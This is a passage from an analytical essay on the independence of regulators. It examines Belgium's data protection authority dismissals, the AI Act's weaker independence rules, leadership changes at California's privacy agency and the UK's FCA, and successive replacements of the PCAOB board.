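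The standard also affects countries outside the EU. In 2017 the Court objected to a draft agreement on airline passenger data because Canada had not guaranteed independent supervision. Removals from American oversight boards raise the same problem for transatlantic data transfers.

### The conflict in Belgium

Belgium had all these rules in force when its data protection authority broke down. In 2019 parliament appointed five directors for renewable six-year terms, according to Mondaq's *Belgian House Of Representatives Appoints New Commissioner And Directors To Belgian DPA*. David Stevens was president. Alexandra Jaspar led the Knowledge Centre, which gives opinions on draft laws, and Charlotte Dereppe led the front office. Part-time external members also voted on the Knowledge Centre's opinions and on penalties.

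Some of those external members worked for the government they were supposed to supervise. The best known, Frank Robben, ran the social security data exchange, the national eHealth platform and Smals, a public IT provider, ActuIA reported. In June 2021 the Commission began proceedings against Belgium, the first member state to face such proceedings under the GDPR (Jordan, 2021, *Notes from the IAPP Europe Managing Director, 11 June 2021*). According to Reuters, the Commission objected that some members reported to a management committee dependent on the government or had taken part in official Covid contact-tracing projects. The Commission sent a second, sterner letter in November.

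The immediate dispute was over by April 2022, but by then ministers had approved a bill that would end the mandates of all the external members. The European Data Protection Board (2022), which brings the national authorities together, warned Belgium's prime minister that this might breach the Hungarian ruling. Belgium had appointed people who were not independent, but removing them all at once would also threaten independence. The safer course was to ask each member with a conflict of interest to give up one of their two jobs.

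The Board also objected to a separate bill that would have made the authority use a shared government service for personnel, IT and finance, despite the GDPR's rule on staff. It also objected that the reform bill would have allowed parliament to dismiss members who obstructed the authority's work or failed to act collegially. The Belgian Data Protection Authority said in its *Opinion on preliminary draft law amending the act of 3 December 2017* that a few targeted adjustments would have been enough, and that most of its departments worked properly given how little money they had.

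Several of its own directors disagreed. Jaspar and Dereppe had sent parliament a ten-page letter saying that Stevens's actions had made the authority unworkable, according to The Brussels Times' *Data protection authority 'no longer able to fulfil its mission'*. Jaspar resigned in December 2021. She accused Stevens of defending the interests of powerful people instead of citizens' privacy, GRC World Forums reported. In March 2022 the national Court of Audit found that the five directors could not work together, that each decided cases alone and that a large backlog had built up, according to the IT magazine Computable.

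On 20 July 2022, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives voted to remove both Stevens, the authority's president, and Dereppe, one of the two directors who had complained about him. The Chamber's *Compte rendu intégral* (2022) records a 46-minute closed session on the dismissals that day, with five minutes' speaking time for each party group. According to Computable, Stevens called the decision an attack on the authority's independence and said he would contest it.

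The public record does not reveal whether either of them had committed serious misconduct. The audit described a board that did not function, which does not establish serious misconduct by a member. The reform bill's new grounds for dismissal (obstruction and lack of collegiality) fit the situation much better than the GDPR's two, which suggests that ministers saw the gap. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives later listed Stevens among the eligible candidates for his old post, which is hard to reconcile with a finding that he no longer met the conditions for the job.

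No court had to resolve any of this, because Belgian law gave the dismissed directors no way to challenge the decision. The Commission opened new proceedings in January 2023 for that reason alone. It said dismissed members should be "entitled to an effective remedy before a court", according to Belga News Agency's *European Commission launches three new infringement proceedings against Belgium*. On this point the Belgian directors were worse off than Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve, who could ask a judge to review the reasons for her removal and kept her job in the meantime. A list of permitted grounds gives an official little protection if the body that wants the dismissal also makes the final decision on whether those grounds exist.

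Tenure protection may also have prolonged the conflict. None of the five directors could dismiss another, and parliament could not lawfully replace them just for failing to get along. The quarrel might have ended sooner under a single head or a chair with clear authority over colleagues, though with less protection for a dissenting director.

### Who chooses the regulator

The GDPR restricts appointments far less than dismissals. It requires a transparent procedure and suitable qualifications, but a governing party can meet both requirements and still choose someone it expects to be friendly. Hungary's prime minister proposed the head of the authority that would review his government's bills.

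In 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had worked in public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, as one of its three data protection commissioners. The Irish authority is the lead EU privacy regulator for Meta, which owns both services. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to the European Commission about the selection process. Past employment does not prove bias, and a regulator needs people who know how these companies work. But Article 53 protects a commissioner who turns out to be a bad choice as firmly as any other, so strong rules on dismissal make the selection more important.

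### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires each member state to designate authorities to supervise AI systems on its market. Article 70 requires them to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It does not require "complete" independence, as the GDPR does, and it omits nearly all the protections that make that requirement effective. It sets no minimum term and no grounds for dismissal, and it does not entitle an authority to choose its own staff or have its own budget. A ministry department could probably qualify. The independence requirement does not apply to the EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

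Article 70 has firmer requirements on expertise. Authorities must have enough permanently available staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and states must report to the Commission every two years on the authorities' finances and staffing. These requirements do not prevent a state from replacing the head of an authority after every election.

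A dismissed AI supervisor might ask the Court of Justice to rule as it did in Jóri's case. The 1995 directive did not mention dismissal either, and a threat of removal presumably affects AI regulators much as it affects privacy regulators. But I would not expect the argument to succeed, because the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantee independent supervision of personal data but not of AI. The legislators of 2024 also had the GDPR's detailed protections as a model and mostly left them out.

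Hungary's plans show how much room this leaves. Liber and Bereczki (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, describe a planned AI council with delegates from the privacy authority, the central bank and the competition authority, but also from the state's Digital Government Agency. Its mixed membership is less troubling than Belgium's was because the council would issue guidelines and opinions but would not enforce the Act.

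The legislators kept the stricter model for the uses of AI they considered most dangerous to liberty. Under Article 74, the supervisor of high-risk systems in policing, migration, border control and the courts must be a data protection authority or a body that meets equivalent conditions of independence. An official who oversees police facial recognition is therefore guaranteed a term of at least four years, while one who oversees hiring software may have no guaranteed term.

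## When the founding head leaves

A rule against dismissal helps only an official who wants to stay. The founding head of an oversight body, the first person to hold its top executive post, often leaves by choice, because another job comes up or the work of building the body seems finished. Others leave because a minister declines to renew their contract, which the rule does not prevent. In either case, the body keeps its statute and legal powers but may lose a good deal that the statute does not cover.

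### What a founder carries

The statute behind a new regulator usually lists duties without ranking them. Proposition 24, the 2020 ballot measure that created California's privacy agency, gave it rules to write and a law to enforce. The agency began with one employee, its executive director, Ashkan Soltani. In *Note from the Executive Director*, Soltani (2024) recalled finishing the first set of rules with fewer than a dozen staff. The agency did not gain the power to begin enforcement until July 2023. A founding head makes many such choices about what to do first, and a successor can legally reverse most of them.

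The founder also recruits the people who run each division, and some of them stay after the founder leaves and keep working as they did before. Under Soltani, the California agency hired Michael Macko as its first head of enforcement. According to *Former Head of Enforcement for the California Privacy Protection Agency Joins Latham* (LawFuel, 2026), a law firm's press release, Macko built the programme from nothing and supervised the agency's approach to fines. Those decisions affected what companies had to fear from the agency more than most of the statute's wording did.

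Working relations with legislators are harder to hand over. A legislator may support a bill because the director has privately promised to use a new power sparingly. A new director can repeat the promise but has no record of keeping it. A deputy who deals with the legislature every week can preserve some of this trust by staying.

Unwritten practice, such as how many warnings a company gets before a fine or whether staff will answer an informal question, is most likely to survive if someone writes it down while the people who developed it are still there. Macko's division did this through enforcement advisories, one of which explained that companies should not demand needless personal data from people making privacy requests. In August 2026, a year and a half after Soltani left, the board fined LocateSmarter, a data broker, partly for requiring the last four digits of a Social Security number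 before it would let people opt out of the sale of their data. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CalPrivacy Brings First Action Against a Data Broker* (2026) referred readers back to the advisory.

A successor inherits the least at a body with no statute or rules of its own, such as the US AI Safety Institute, which Elizabeth Kelly left in February 2025.

### California's at-will board and its first director

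The California agency allows a fairly clean comparison because its founding head left while its main statute stayed in place and its most contested rules were still in draft. Officials named its first board on 17 March 2021, according to CalChamber Alert's *California Officials Announce Appointments to California Privacy Protection Agency Board* (2021). Board members serve at will, for at most eight consecutive years, under the section reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

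Another section, in Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020), requires members to remain "free from external influence, whether direct or indirect" and to take no instructions, wording very close to Article 52 of the GDPR. California adopted the European duty of independence without the European protection against dismissal, so a governor may not instruct a member but may dismiss one for being uncooperative. Only the split of appointments among four authorities limits that power.

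The board chooses the executive director by majority vote, according to Manatt's *California Privacy Update*. *Cal. Civ. Code § 1798.199.30* sets no term for the director, requires the director to follow the agency's policies, and places other employees under the state's civil service laws. The director therefore manages the staff who draft the rules, while the board decides whether to adopt them. Replacing the director can change what the board sees, but the board's voting membership stays the same.

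The California Privacy Protection Agency's board appointed Soltani, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, in October 2021. On 8 November 2024 he announced that he would leave in January. By then the agency had about 45 employees in seven divisions, according to its *CPPA Executive Director To Depart in Early 2025*. He appears to have left voluntarily, and said the agency was no longer a "startup" and could manage without him.

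The agency then had no permanent director until 1 April 2025, when Tom Kemp took over. Kemp had founded a cybersecurity company and written a book called *Containing Big Tech*. He had also advised on Proposition 24 and on the Delete Act, the state's data broker law, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. Given this record, the board was probably not looking for a director who would go easy on technology companies.

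### How the automated decision-making rules shrank

Proposition 24 requires the agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology, software that uses personal data to make decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. The agency drafted these together with rules on cybersecurity audits and on risk assessments, the written reviews a company must carry out before using personal data in risky ways. The early drafts were broad, covering software that substantially helped a human decide as well as software that replaced one. They also required a risk assessment before a company used behavioural advertising, which targets people using profiles of their activity.

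The board saw the first full estimate of the draft's economic effects at its meeting on the day Soltani announced his departure. Privacy World (2024), a law firm's blog, reported the estimate as more than $4 billion in the first year, excluding compliance costs for businesses based outside California. The draft then went out for public comment until 19 February 2025.

On the last day of the comment period, 18 state legislators sent a letter on official letterhead asking the agency to start again. The California Chamber of Commerce had drafted it, the lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed to Bloomberg Law (*California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule*, 2025). The agency needed someone with standing in the legislature, but it had no permanent director at the time.

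On 4 April the board told staff to revise and narrow the draft. On 23 April (Fisher Phillips, *Newsom vs. Privacy Watchdog*, 2025), Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board that the rules could "impose substantial costs" and that it could do its duty without "venturing into areas beyond its mandate".

Staff brought a much narrower draft to the next meeting, on 1 May. It dropped behavioural advertising and every use of the term "artificial intelligence". The National Law Review reported that its definition of automated decision-making covered only technology that would "replace or substantially replace" human decisions. An employer whose software ranks applicants could therefore try to avoid the rules by having a manager make the final choice. Companies would only have to identify and document the personal data their systems used, and would no longer have to explain how they ensured its quality.

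The agency's staff estimated that the changes would cut first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt 90% of the businesses originally covered, according to *California regulator weakens AI rules*, a CalMatters report republished by LAist. In *CPPA Board tees up new consultation*, LaCasse reported a smaller drop in direct costs, of 64%, so the two estimates probably cover different periods or different parts of the package.

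The board unanimously approved the narrower draft for another round of comment and adopted the final rules by five votes to none on 24 July 2025. The final version was weaker than what Soltani's staff had drafted, but it still applies to decisions that grant or deny someone financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. These are the decisions that affect people most, and no other state had rules as comprehensive, according to Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*.

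### Three explanations for the narrower rules

Soltani's departure does not seem to explain why the agency cut back the broad draft issued under him, even though it did so within four weeks of Kemp's arrival. The board ordered the change on 4 April, when Kemp had been in the job for three days. He had no vote, and he later defended the agency's authority to make such rules. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the ballot measure required the agency to write them and contained "no carve out".

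A weaker version of this explanation, that Soltani might have made the staff stop cutting sooner, is more plausible. Jennifer Urban, the board's chair since 2021, complained at the May meeting that the staff's cuts went "further than the board's guidance in early April". In her view, the staff had "cut to the bone" of what the statute required. The drafters worked for Kemp during those weeks. But the governor's letter arrived in the same four weeks and could explain the extra cuts equally well.

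LAist's report links the retreat to the departure of Soltani and Vinhcent Le, two leaders seen as pro-consumer. Le, a founding board member, had led the drafting of the automated decision-making rules, so the board lost the member who knew the draft best and had the most reason to defend it. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas appointed Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher, to Le's seat (CITRIS, *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*).

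An earlier departure had the opposite effect. Lydia de la Torre, another founding member, voted in 2024 against advancing the automated decision-making rules and left the board that year. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Outgoing CPPA Board Member Discusses Rulemaking and Looming Privacy Issues* reports that she resigned, while IAPP reported that her three-year term had ended. The statute sets the eight-year limit but no three-year term. Drew Liebert, a former chief of staff to the Senate majority leader, replaced her. At the May meeting he asked staff to study an earlier deadline for the largest companies' cybersecurity audits, which would be a surprising request from a member appointed to please business.

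The most persistent sceptic was Alastair Mactaggart, who wrote Proposition 24 and paid for much of the campaign behind California's first privacy law. A critical account by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*, traces the retreat to his objections, which began well before the governor's letter. He thought the draft went beyond the statute. He also feared that companies would overwhelm the small agency with lawsuits or persuade Congress to override California's privacy law, according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported that he found even the May draft too broad. But he was only one of five members, and the final votes were unanimous, so Le's single vote would not have changed the result.

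Outside pressure best fits the order of events. Newsom wrote in his letter that his office had been raising concerns with agency staff "over the last year", so the pressure began while Soltani was still in charge. Business groups were already dominating the process. Soltani said that before the agency held listening sessions around the state, 90% of the comments on the draft had come from businesses and their representatives. The legislature also appears to have influenced the board, whose members said they deleted the term "artificial intelligence" to leave room for a comprehensive state AI law.

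The Chamber of Commerce disputes this account. After the July vote, CalChamber (2025) complained that requests from the governor and legislators had "fallen on deaf ears". But the May draft followed the governor's main request, and a lobby that wins most of what it wanted still has reason to complain about the rest. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, blamed "intense lobbying" for the weakening. Neither organisation is neutral, and the cuts themselves are better evidence than either statement.

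Newsom could also put pressure on Urban and the other member he had appointed because he could remove them at will. There is no public sign that he threatened either of them. Urban openly criticised the cuts eight days after Newsom's letter, but then voted for them. The European court's idea of "prior compliance" would cover a member who softened a rule to keep a seat. Outsiders could not observe that motive, though, and Urban's public criticism is some evidence that she did not have it.

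Pressure from the governor, legislators and business most likely persuaded the board, which already had doubters, to make the cuts, and the $4 billion estimate probably helped. The departures of Soltani and Le may have made the cuts deeper but probably did not cause them, since Soltani would have faced the same pressure had he stayed, and the decision belonged to the board.

### Enforcement under Kemp

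The agency's enforcement grew after Soltani left, which suggests that his exit did not make the whole agency more timid. The table lists the fines it has announced under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, which Proposition 24 amended.

| Date of decision or announcement | Company | Fine | Leadership at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Honda | $632,500 | No permanent director; Macko heads enforcement |
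| May 2025 | Todd Snyder | $345,178 | Kemp; Macko |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1,350,000 | Kemp; Macko |
| February 2026 | PlayOn Sports | $1,100,000 | Kemp; Macko |
| February 2026 | Ford | $375,703 | Kemp; Macko |
| August 2026 | LocateSmarter (also under the Delete Act) | $116,490 | Kemp; Macko |
| November 2026 | Federal Express | $2,975,000 | Kemp; acting head of enforcement |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1,550,000 | Kemp; acting head of enforcement |
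| November 2026 | Filson | $217,987 | Kemp; acting head of enforcement |

The fines total about $8.7 million, and the agency issued none of them while Soltani was director. Comparing the two directors by fines gives Kemp too much credit, because Soltani's staff opened cases that led to fines after he left. The Honda and Todd Snyder cases concerned conduct in 2023, and Soltani's farewell note mentioned "dozens of open investigations". The agency issued the Honda fine between the two directors' terms, when it had no permanent head.

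Kemp's tenure accounts for more of the agency's later growth. By September 2025 the agency was receiving 150 complaints a week and had "hundreds of open investigations", according to the law firm Perkins Coie. In May 2026 the agency joined the attorney general and local prosecutors in a $12.75 million penalty against General Motors over data from connected cars. By November 2026 it had brought 17 actions against data brokers, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026).

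The orders now do more than impose fines. Federal Express must list and test the tracking technology on its websites every quarter. Filson, a clothing retailer, had to stop sending data from customers' devices to advertising companies until it could certify compliance. Filson's fine was low because the company showed that it could not pay millions, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

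Much of this work continued projects from the founding period. Under Soltani, the agency was already building a platform that lets Californians use one request to tell every registered data broker to delete their information. Kemp launched it in January 2026, and more than 600,000 people had used it by November. Under Kemp, the agency also appointed its first chief auditor, Sabrina Boyson Ross, in February 2026 to lead a new audits division (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026). Ross had been a director of public policy at Meta. The division's first audit examined how gig-economy platforms handle the data of customers and workers, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Targets Gig Economy In Inaugural Audit*.

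Relations with the legislature recovered from the quarrel of early 2025, or perhaps the quarrel had only been about the AI rules. The board endorsed four privacy bills at the same May 2025 meeting where it cut those rules. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026), the state enacted a law in September 2026 that strengthened the right to have personal data deleted. Senator Josh Becker wrote the law, and the agency sponsored it.

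The board has not restored the provisions it cut in 2025. Mactaggart said at the final vote that "nothing is written in stone", IAPP reported, and Kemp spoke of trying again. Yet in an autumn 2025 interview with IAPP, Kemp said that the agency was not necessarily positioning itself as the state's AI regulator. The rule proposals in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November concern opt-out signals, obstacles to privacy requests, and notices to consumers. None of their titles suggests a plan to restore the rules on behavioural advertising or on software that assists a human decision. People easily forget provisions that a board cuts before adoption, because the cuts don't require any company to change what it does.

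The agency now faces a second change of leaders. Macko had left for the law firm Latham & Watkins by October 2026. On 24 November, Kemp announced that he would leave in December, after about 20 months. Lara Kehoe Hoffman, the acting head of enforcement, was in charge when the agency announced the Federal Express fine, its largest. The three November cases account for more than half of the money in the table. The fines are not proof that Macko's departure was harmless, because the first two concerned conduct from about two years earlier. If cases still take that long, a fall in new investigations in late 2026 might not show up in fines until 2028.

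Continuity will depend on the chair and on staff below the director. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *About CalPrivacy* lists Lisa Kim among its senior lawyers. Kim helped draft the first rules under the state's privacy law while working for the attorney general, before the agency existed, and she handled the Federal Express and Hertz cases in 2026. Urban is the only founding member still on the board. Nicole Ozer, a civil liberties lawyer who spent more than 20 years at the ACLU of Northern California, took Nonnecke's seat in December 2025. The Record's *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board* suggested that her appointment could affect the agency's work considerably. If the board reopens the automated decision-making rules, her vote will matter more than who becomes the next director.

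### Martin Wheatley and the Financial Conduct Authority

Martin Wheatley, the first chief executive of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), did not choose when to leave. The FCA began work in April 2013 and regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Wheatley had promised a regulator that would "shoot first and ask questions later", and in November 2014 the FCA fined five banks £1.1 billion for failing to stop traders from manipulating currency markets.

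The Treasury appoints the FCA's chief executive. In July 2015 the Chancellor, George Osborne, decided not to renew Wheatley's contract, which ran until March 2016. Osborne praised Wheatley's work but said the next stage needed different leadership. Wheatley stepped down that September. The government did not have to allege misconduct, because it was declining to offer a second term and Wheatley agreed to go early. Hungary had made a similar point to the European court, arguing that hope of reappointment can influence an official as much as fear of dismissal. In 2016 Parliament gave the post a fixed term of five years, but the Treasury can still decline to renew it.

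Tracey McDermott, a senior FCA official, became acting chief executive. News emerged at the end of December 2015 that the FCA had dropped a planned review of culture in banks, which would have examined whether pay, promotion and management still encouraged the behaviour behind earlier scandals. The FCA said that banks differed too much for a single review to be useful and that it would deal with them individually. Opposition politicians suspected that the Treasury was behind the decision. McDermott denied this before the House of Commons Treasury Committee in January 2016 and said that the FCA had made the decision itself.

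Her denial may well be accurate, but the Treasury had just replaced the regulator's head and was looking for a permanent successor, so FCA officials could guess what it wanted without being told. Osborne was also softening policy in other ways. In October 2015 the government abandoned a plan to make senior bankers prove they had taken reasonable steps to prevent wrongdoing in their departments. The same change in government policy may have led to both Wheatley's departure and the cancellation of the review. The FCA's explanation is also possible, since regulators often drop reviews that would take a lot of staff time and produce a vague report.

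The record of fines is weaker evidence than it looks. The FCA imposed about £1.47 billion in 2014, £905 million in 2015 and only £22 million in 2016. Most of the earlier money came from a few huge cases over the manipulation of currency markets and benchmark interest rates. Those cases were ending, so the totals would have fallen sharply under Wheatley too.

One large project from Wheatley's period survived. New rules that make named senior managers personally responsible for parts of a bank took effect in March 2016, while McDermott was still acting chief executive. Parliament had already put the main elements of the rules into law, and banks had spent months preparing for them. The culture review had no such support and was only an item in an annual plan, so the people who wrote the plan could delete it.

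### Benjamin Lawsky's virtual-currency licence

Benjamin Lawsky, the first superintendent of New York's Department of Financial Services, finished his best-known rule the month he left. The state formed the department in 2011 by merging its banking and insurance regulators, and the department now also houses the state's new AI office. The governor can dismiss the superintendent at will. Lawsky became known for acting before federal agencies were ready. For example, in 2012 he threatened to revoke Standard Chartered's licence to operate in New York over transactions with Iran, and he obtained a $340 million settlement within days.

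On 3 June 2015 Lawsky published the final text of the BitLicense, a rule requiring companies to get a licence before they store, exchange or transmit virtual currency for New Yorkers. Licensed companies must hold enough capital, check for money laundering, protect their computer systems and get approval for major new products. Lawsky left later that month to start a consulting firm. Companies already in the business had 45 days after the rule took effect to apply, so other people decided all the applications.

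The department was slow to grant licences. It granted the first, to the payments company Circle, in September 2015 under an acting superintendent, and only the third, to the exchange Coinbase, in January 2017. Several virtual-currency companies stopped serving New York rather than apply. It is hard to know how much of the delay came from Lawsky's departure. The rule was demanding and the industry was new to bank-style supervision, so the department might have been no faster if he had stayed. Still, the people who interpreted the requirements had often not negotiated them.

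None of the superintendents who followed Lawsky in the next decade repealed the rule. In January 2023 the department fined Coinbase $50 million for weak controls against money laundering. By then repeal would have annoyed the companies that had paid to comply and did not want unlicensed competitors.

Lawsky's successors changed how the department used his rule. His text allowed the superintendent to grant a conditional licence to a company that did not yet meet every requirement. In 2020 Linda Lacewell, then superintendent, proposed using that clause to let newcomers operate in partnership with companies that already had approval, and PayPal received the first such licence that October. Lacewell could make the rule easier on newcomers without amending it because Lawsky had left so much to the superintendent's discretion.

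## Removing board members

An appointing authority that dislikes what a board is doing can replace most or all of its members to create a new majority, or remove enough of them that the board lacks a quorum and cannot vote.

How quickly a removed member can be replaced depends largely on the appointment procedure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the members of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, by its own vote, so it can fill a seat almost as soon as it empties one. A dismissal from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes, also takes effect immediately, but the Senate must confirm the President's choice of replacement, which may take months or years.

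### The PCAOB's first chair

Congress created the PCAOB in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, auditors had largely regulated themselves. The new board would register audit firms, write auditing standards, inspect a sample of audits each year and fine firms that broke the rules.

The SEC's two Democrats wanted John Biggs, a pension fund executive and critic of the accounting industry, as the first chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In October 2002 the commission instead voted three to two for William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA. Within a week newspapers reported that Webster had led the audit committee of US Technologies, a company that investors were suing for fraud. The committee had dismissed an outside auditor who had found weak financial controls. Webster had told the SEC's chair, Harvey Pitt, about the company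 before the vote, but Pitt had not told the other commissioners. Pitt announced his resignation on 5 November, and Webster announced his a week later.

Webster left before the board had begun work, so there was no policy for a successor to reverse. The other members went ahead under an acting chair, Charles Niemeier. In April 2003 they decided that the board would write auditing standards itself instead of leaving the job to the accountants' professional body. This was probably the board's most important early decision. William McDonough, who had run the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, took over as permanent chair in June.

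### Three new boards in nine years

The SEC first replaced the entire board in December 2017. By then led by Jay Clayton, it named five new members, with William Duhnke, a Senate committee aide, as chair. The previous chair, James Doty, had served since 2011. His term had expired in October 2015, but the SEC had neither reappointed nor replaced him. Another member had resigned in 2016. Clayton did not publicly criticise the old board and did not need to announce any dismissals. Staggered terms are supposed to prevent a whole board from being replaced at once, but they only work if the appointing authority fills each seat when its term ends.

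The new board also had to deal with a scandal. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had hired PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect. Duhnke replaced much of the senior staff and shifted the board's emphasis from catching bad audits to preventing them. The board stopped convening its advisory groups, including its investor group. In 2018 it finished new standards on accounting estimates and the use of specialists, but Doty's board had proposed both. Its penalties totaled no more than a few million dollars a year, whereas Doty's board had fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million in a single case in 2016. Some employees complained to the SEC in 2019 that infighting and departures had slowed the work.

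In June 2021, seven weeks after Gary Gensler became its chair, the SEC dismissed Duhnke. It needed no reason, because board members had lost their for-cause protection in 2010. Gensler said only that the board had an opportunity to live up to Congress's vision for it. The month before, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had urged him to replace the whole board for being too lenient. The SEC's two Republicans, Hester Peirce and Elad Roisman, objected that the commission had acted hastily and without a standard it could apply to later removals.

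Erica Williams, a former SEC enforcement lawyer, took over as chair in January 2022 with three other new members. Duane DesParte, who had been acting chair, stayed on. The new board revived the advisory groups, set up an office to represent investors and worked through a long list of outdated standards. It adopted new ones on confirming a company's cash and debts with third parties (2023) and on audit firms' quality control (2024). It also imposed much larger fines.

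| Year | Chair | Inspected audits with serious deficiencies | Total penalties (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Duhnke until June, then DesParte (acting) | 34% | $1 million |
| 2022 | Williams | 40% | $11 million |
| 2023 | Williams | 46% | $20 million |
| 2024 | Williams | 39% | $35 million |

A serious deficiency here means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate had already risen from 29% in 2020 to 34% in 2021, before Williams arrived, so the later increases are poor evidence that her inspectors were stricter. The fines are better evidence, since the board decides how much to ask for. However, one case against KPMG's Dutch firm, over cheating in internal training exams, accounted for $25 million of the 2024 total. Without it, the penalties would have fallen by about half that year.

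Williams left in July 2025, about nine months into a second five-year term. Ho (2026), in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*, reports that Paul Atkins, whom President Trump had made chair of the SEC that April, pushed her out. Weeks before she left, the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. George Botic, another board member, became acting chair.

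On 30 January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm EY, as PCAOB chair. According to Bramwell's *Retired EY Partner Tapped to Lead PCAOB*, three other appointees replaced the remaining Biden-era members, and only Botic kept his seat. Atkins's stated aims were "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors" and a return to the core mission of protecting investors, as quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Appoints New PCAOB Chair and Board Members* (2026). The commission had also approved a smaller 2026 budget that cut the chair's salary by about half. The cut made the pay less extravagant by government standards, but it may also narrow the choice of candidates.

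Two of the new members had been through removal disputes at other agencies. Mark Calabria was the housing finance director whom President Biden dismissed in 2021, on the day *Collins v. Yellen* made it possible. Kyle Hauptman was the only member left on the credit union regulator's board after President Trump fired its two Democrats in April 2025. According to *PCAOB swears in new board member* (Hagy, 2026), Hauptman took his seat at the PCAOB only in August 2026. Replacing the board therefore took more than a year from Williams's departure, even without the need for Senate confirmation.

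Logothetis has concentrated on inspections. In June 2026 he set out plans to overhaul them and to revise the quality control standard adopted under Williams, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. The board has since named a 12-person council to advise on modernising inspections. Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB chief auditor to depart*, reported that the chief auditor, Barbara Vanich, left in July after 17 years at the PCAOB. In August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. It is too early to judge the new board by its fines, because the last large ones, $8.5 million in June 2025 against the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY, came from Williams's board.

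### Does the audit board follow the SEC chair?

Clayton, Gensler and Atkins each replaced the PCAOB's chair within eight months of taking office. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes a shake-up after a change of administration as nothing new, which is true of the last three changes of president but not of the one in 2009. After President Obama took office that year, the SEC waited until 2011 to name Doty and two other members. They filled seats that were vacant or whose terms had run out, and two incumbents stayed.

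The SEC can control the board's standards without removing anyone, because no PCAOB rule takes effect without SEC approval. In 2025 the board's direction on standards changed before most of its members were replaced. Williams's board had adopted rules in November 2024 that would have required large audit firms to publish figures such as partners' workloads and staff turnover. It withdrew them from the SEC in February 2025, after the commission's majority had changed but five months before Williams left. In August 2025, with Botic as acting chair and three of Williams's colleagues still serving, the board postponed the quality control standard by a year.

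Removing board members gives the SEC more control over inspections and penalties. The commission approves the board's budget and can review a sanction afterwards, but it does not vote in advance on which audits the staff examine or which firms the board charges. A new SEC chair who wants different decisions on those matters needs to replace the people who make them. The jump in penalties in Williams's first year suggests that a new board can change enforcement quickly, even allowing for cases that her predecessors had opened.

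So the board's direction now largely follows the SEC chair, though standards already in force change more slowly. For example, Doty's board required firms to name the partner in charge of each audit and to describe the hardest judgements they made, and both requirements survived under Duhnke and Williams. Since *Slaughter*, a president who disagrees with the SEC can also dismiss its commissioners, so very little now separates the White House from a board that Congress meant to keep apart from politics.

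Defenders of this arrangement can reply that elections should change how strict a regulator is, and that Duhnke's removal shows the benefit. For-cause protection would have kept him in office even if his board was too lenient. But audit firms plan around how long they expect a rule to last. A firm that spent 2025 preparing for the quality control standard lost part of that investment and would have done better to wait.

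### A privacy board inside the White House

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended a board inside the executive branch to check that new security powers respected civil liberties. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in 2004 and placed it in the Executive Office of the President. The President could remove any of its five members at will.

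That board sent its first annual report to the White House for review in 2007, and officials there made more than 200 changes. Lanny Davis, the board's only Democrat, resigned in May to protest the editing. The board was legally part of the White House, which regarded the review as normal for a document from one of its own offices.

Congress rebuilt the board that August as an independent agency within the executive branch. The Senate would confirm its five members for staggered six-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could report directly to Congress, and its quorum was set at three. The new statute dropped the sentence about serving at the pleasure of the President and contained no provision on removal.

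The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the new board had no members for four and a half years. The Senate did not confirm President Bush's nominees, and President Obama nominated nobody until the end of 2010. Four members took office in August 2012. The chair, David Medine, followed in May 2013, just before Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

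A working quorum allowed the board to issue its January 2014 report on that programme. The members concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme had no adequate basis in law and should end. They had access to classified material, found little evidence that the programme had helped to stop attacks, and published their reasoning. Congress ended bulk collection the next year. The board was only partly responsible for this, since it had no power to order changes and other reviewers had reached similar conclusions.

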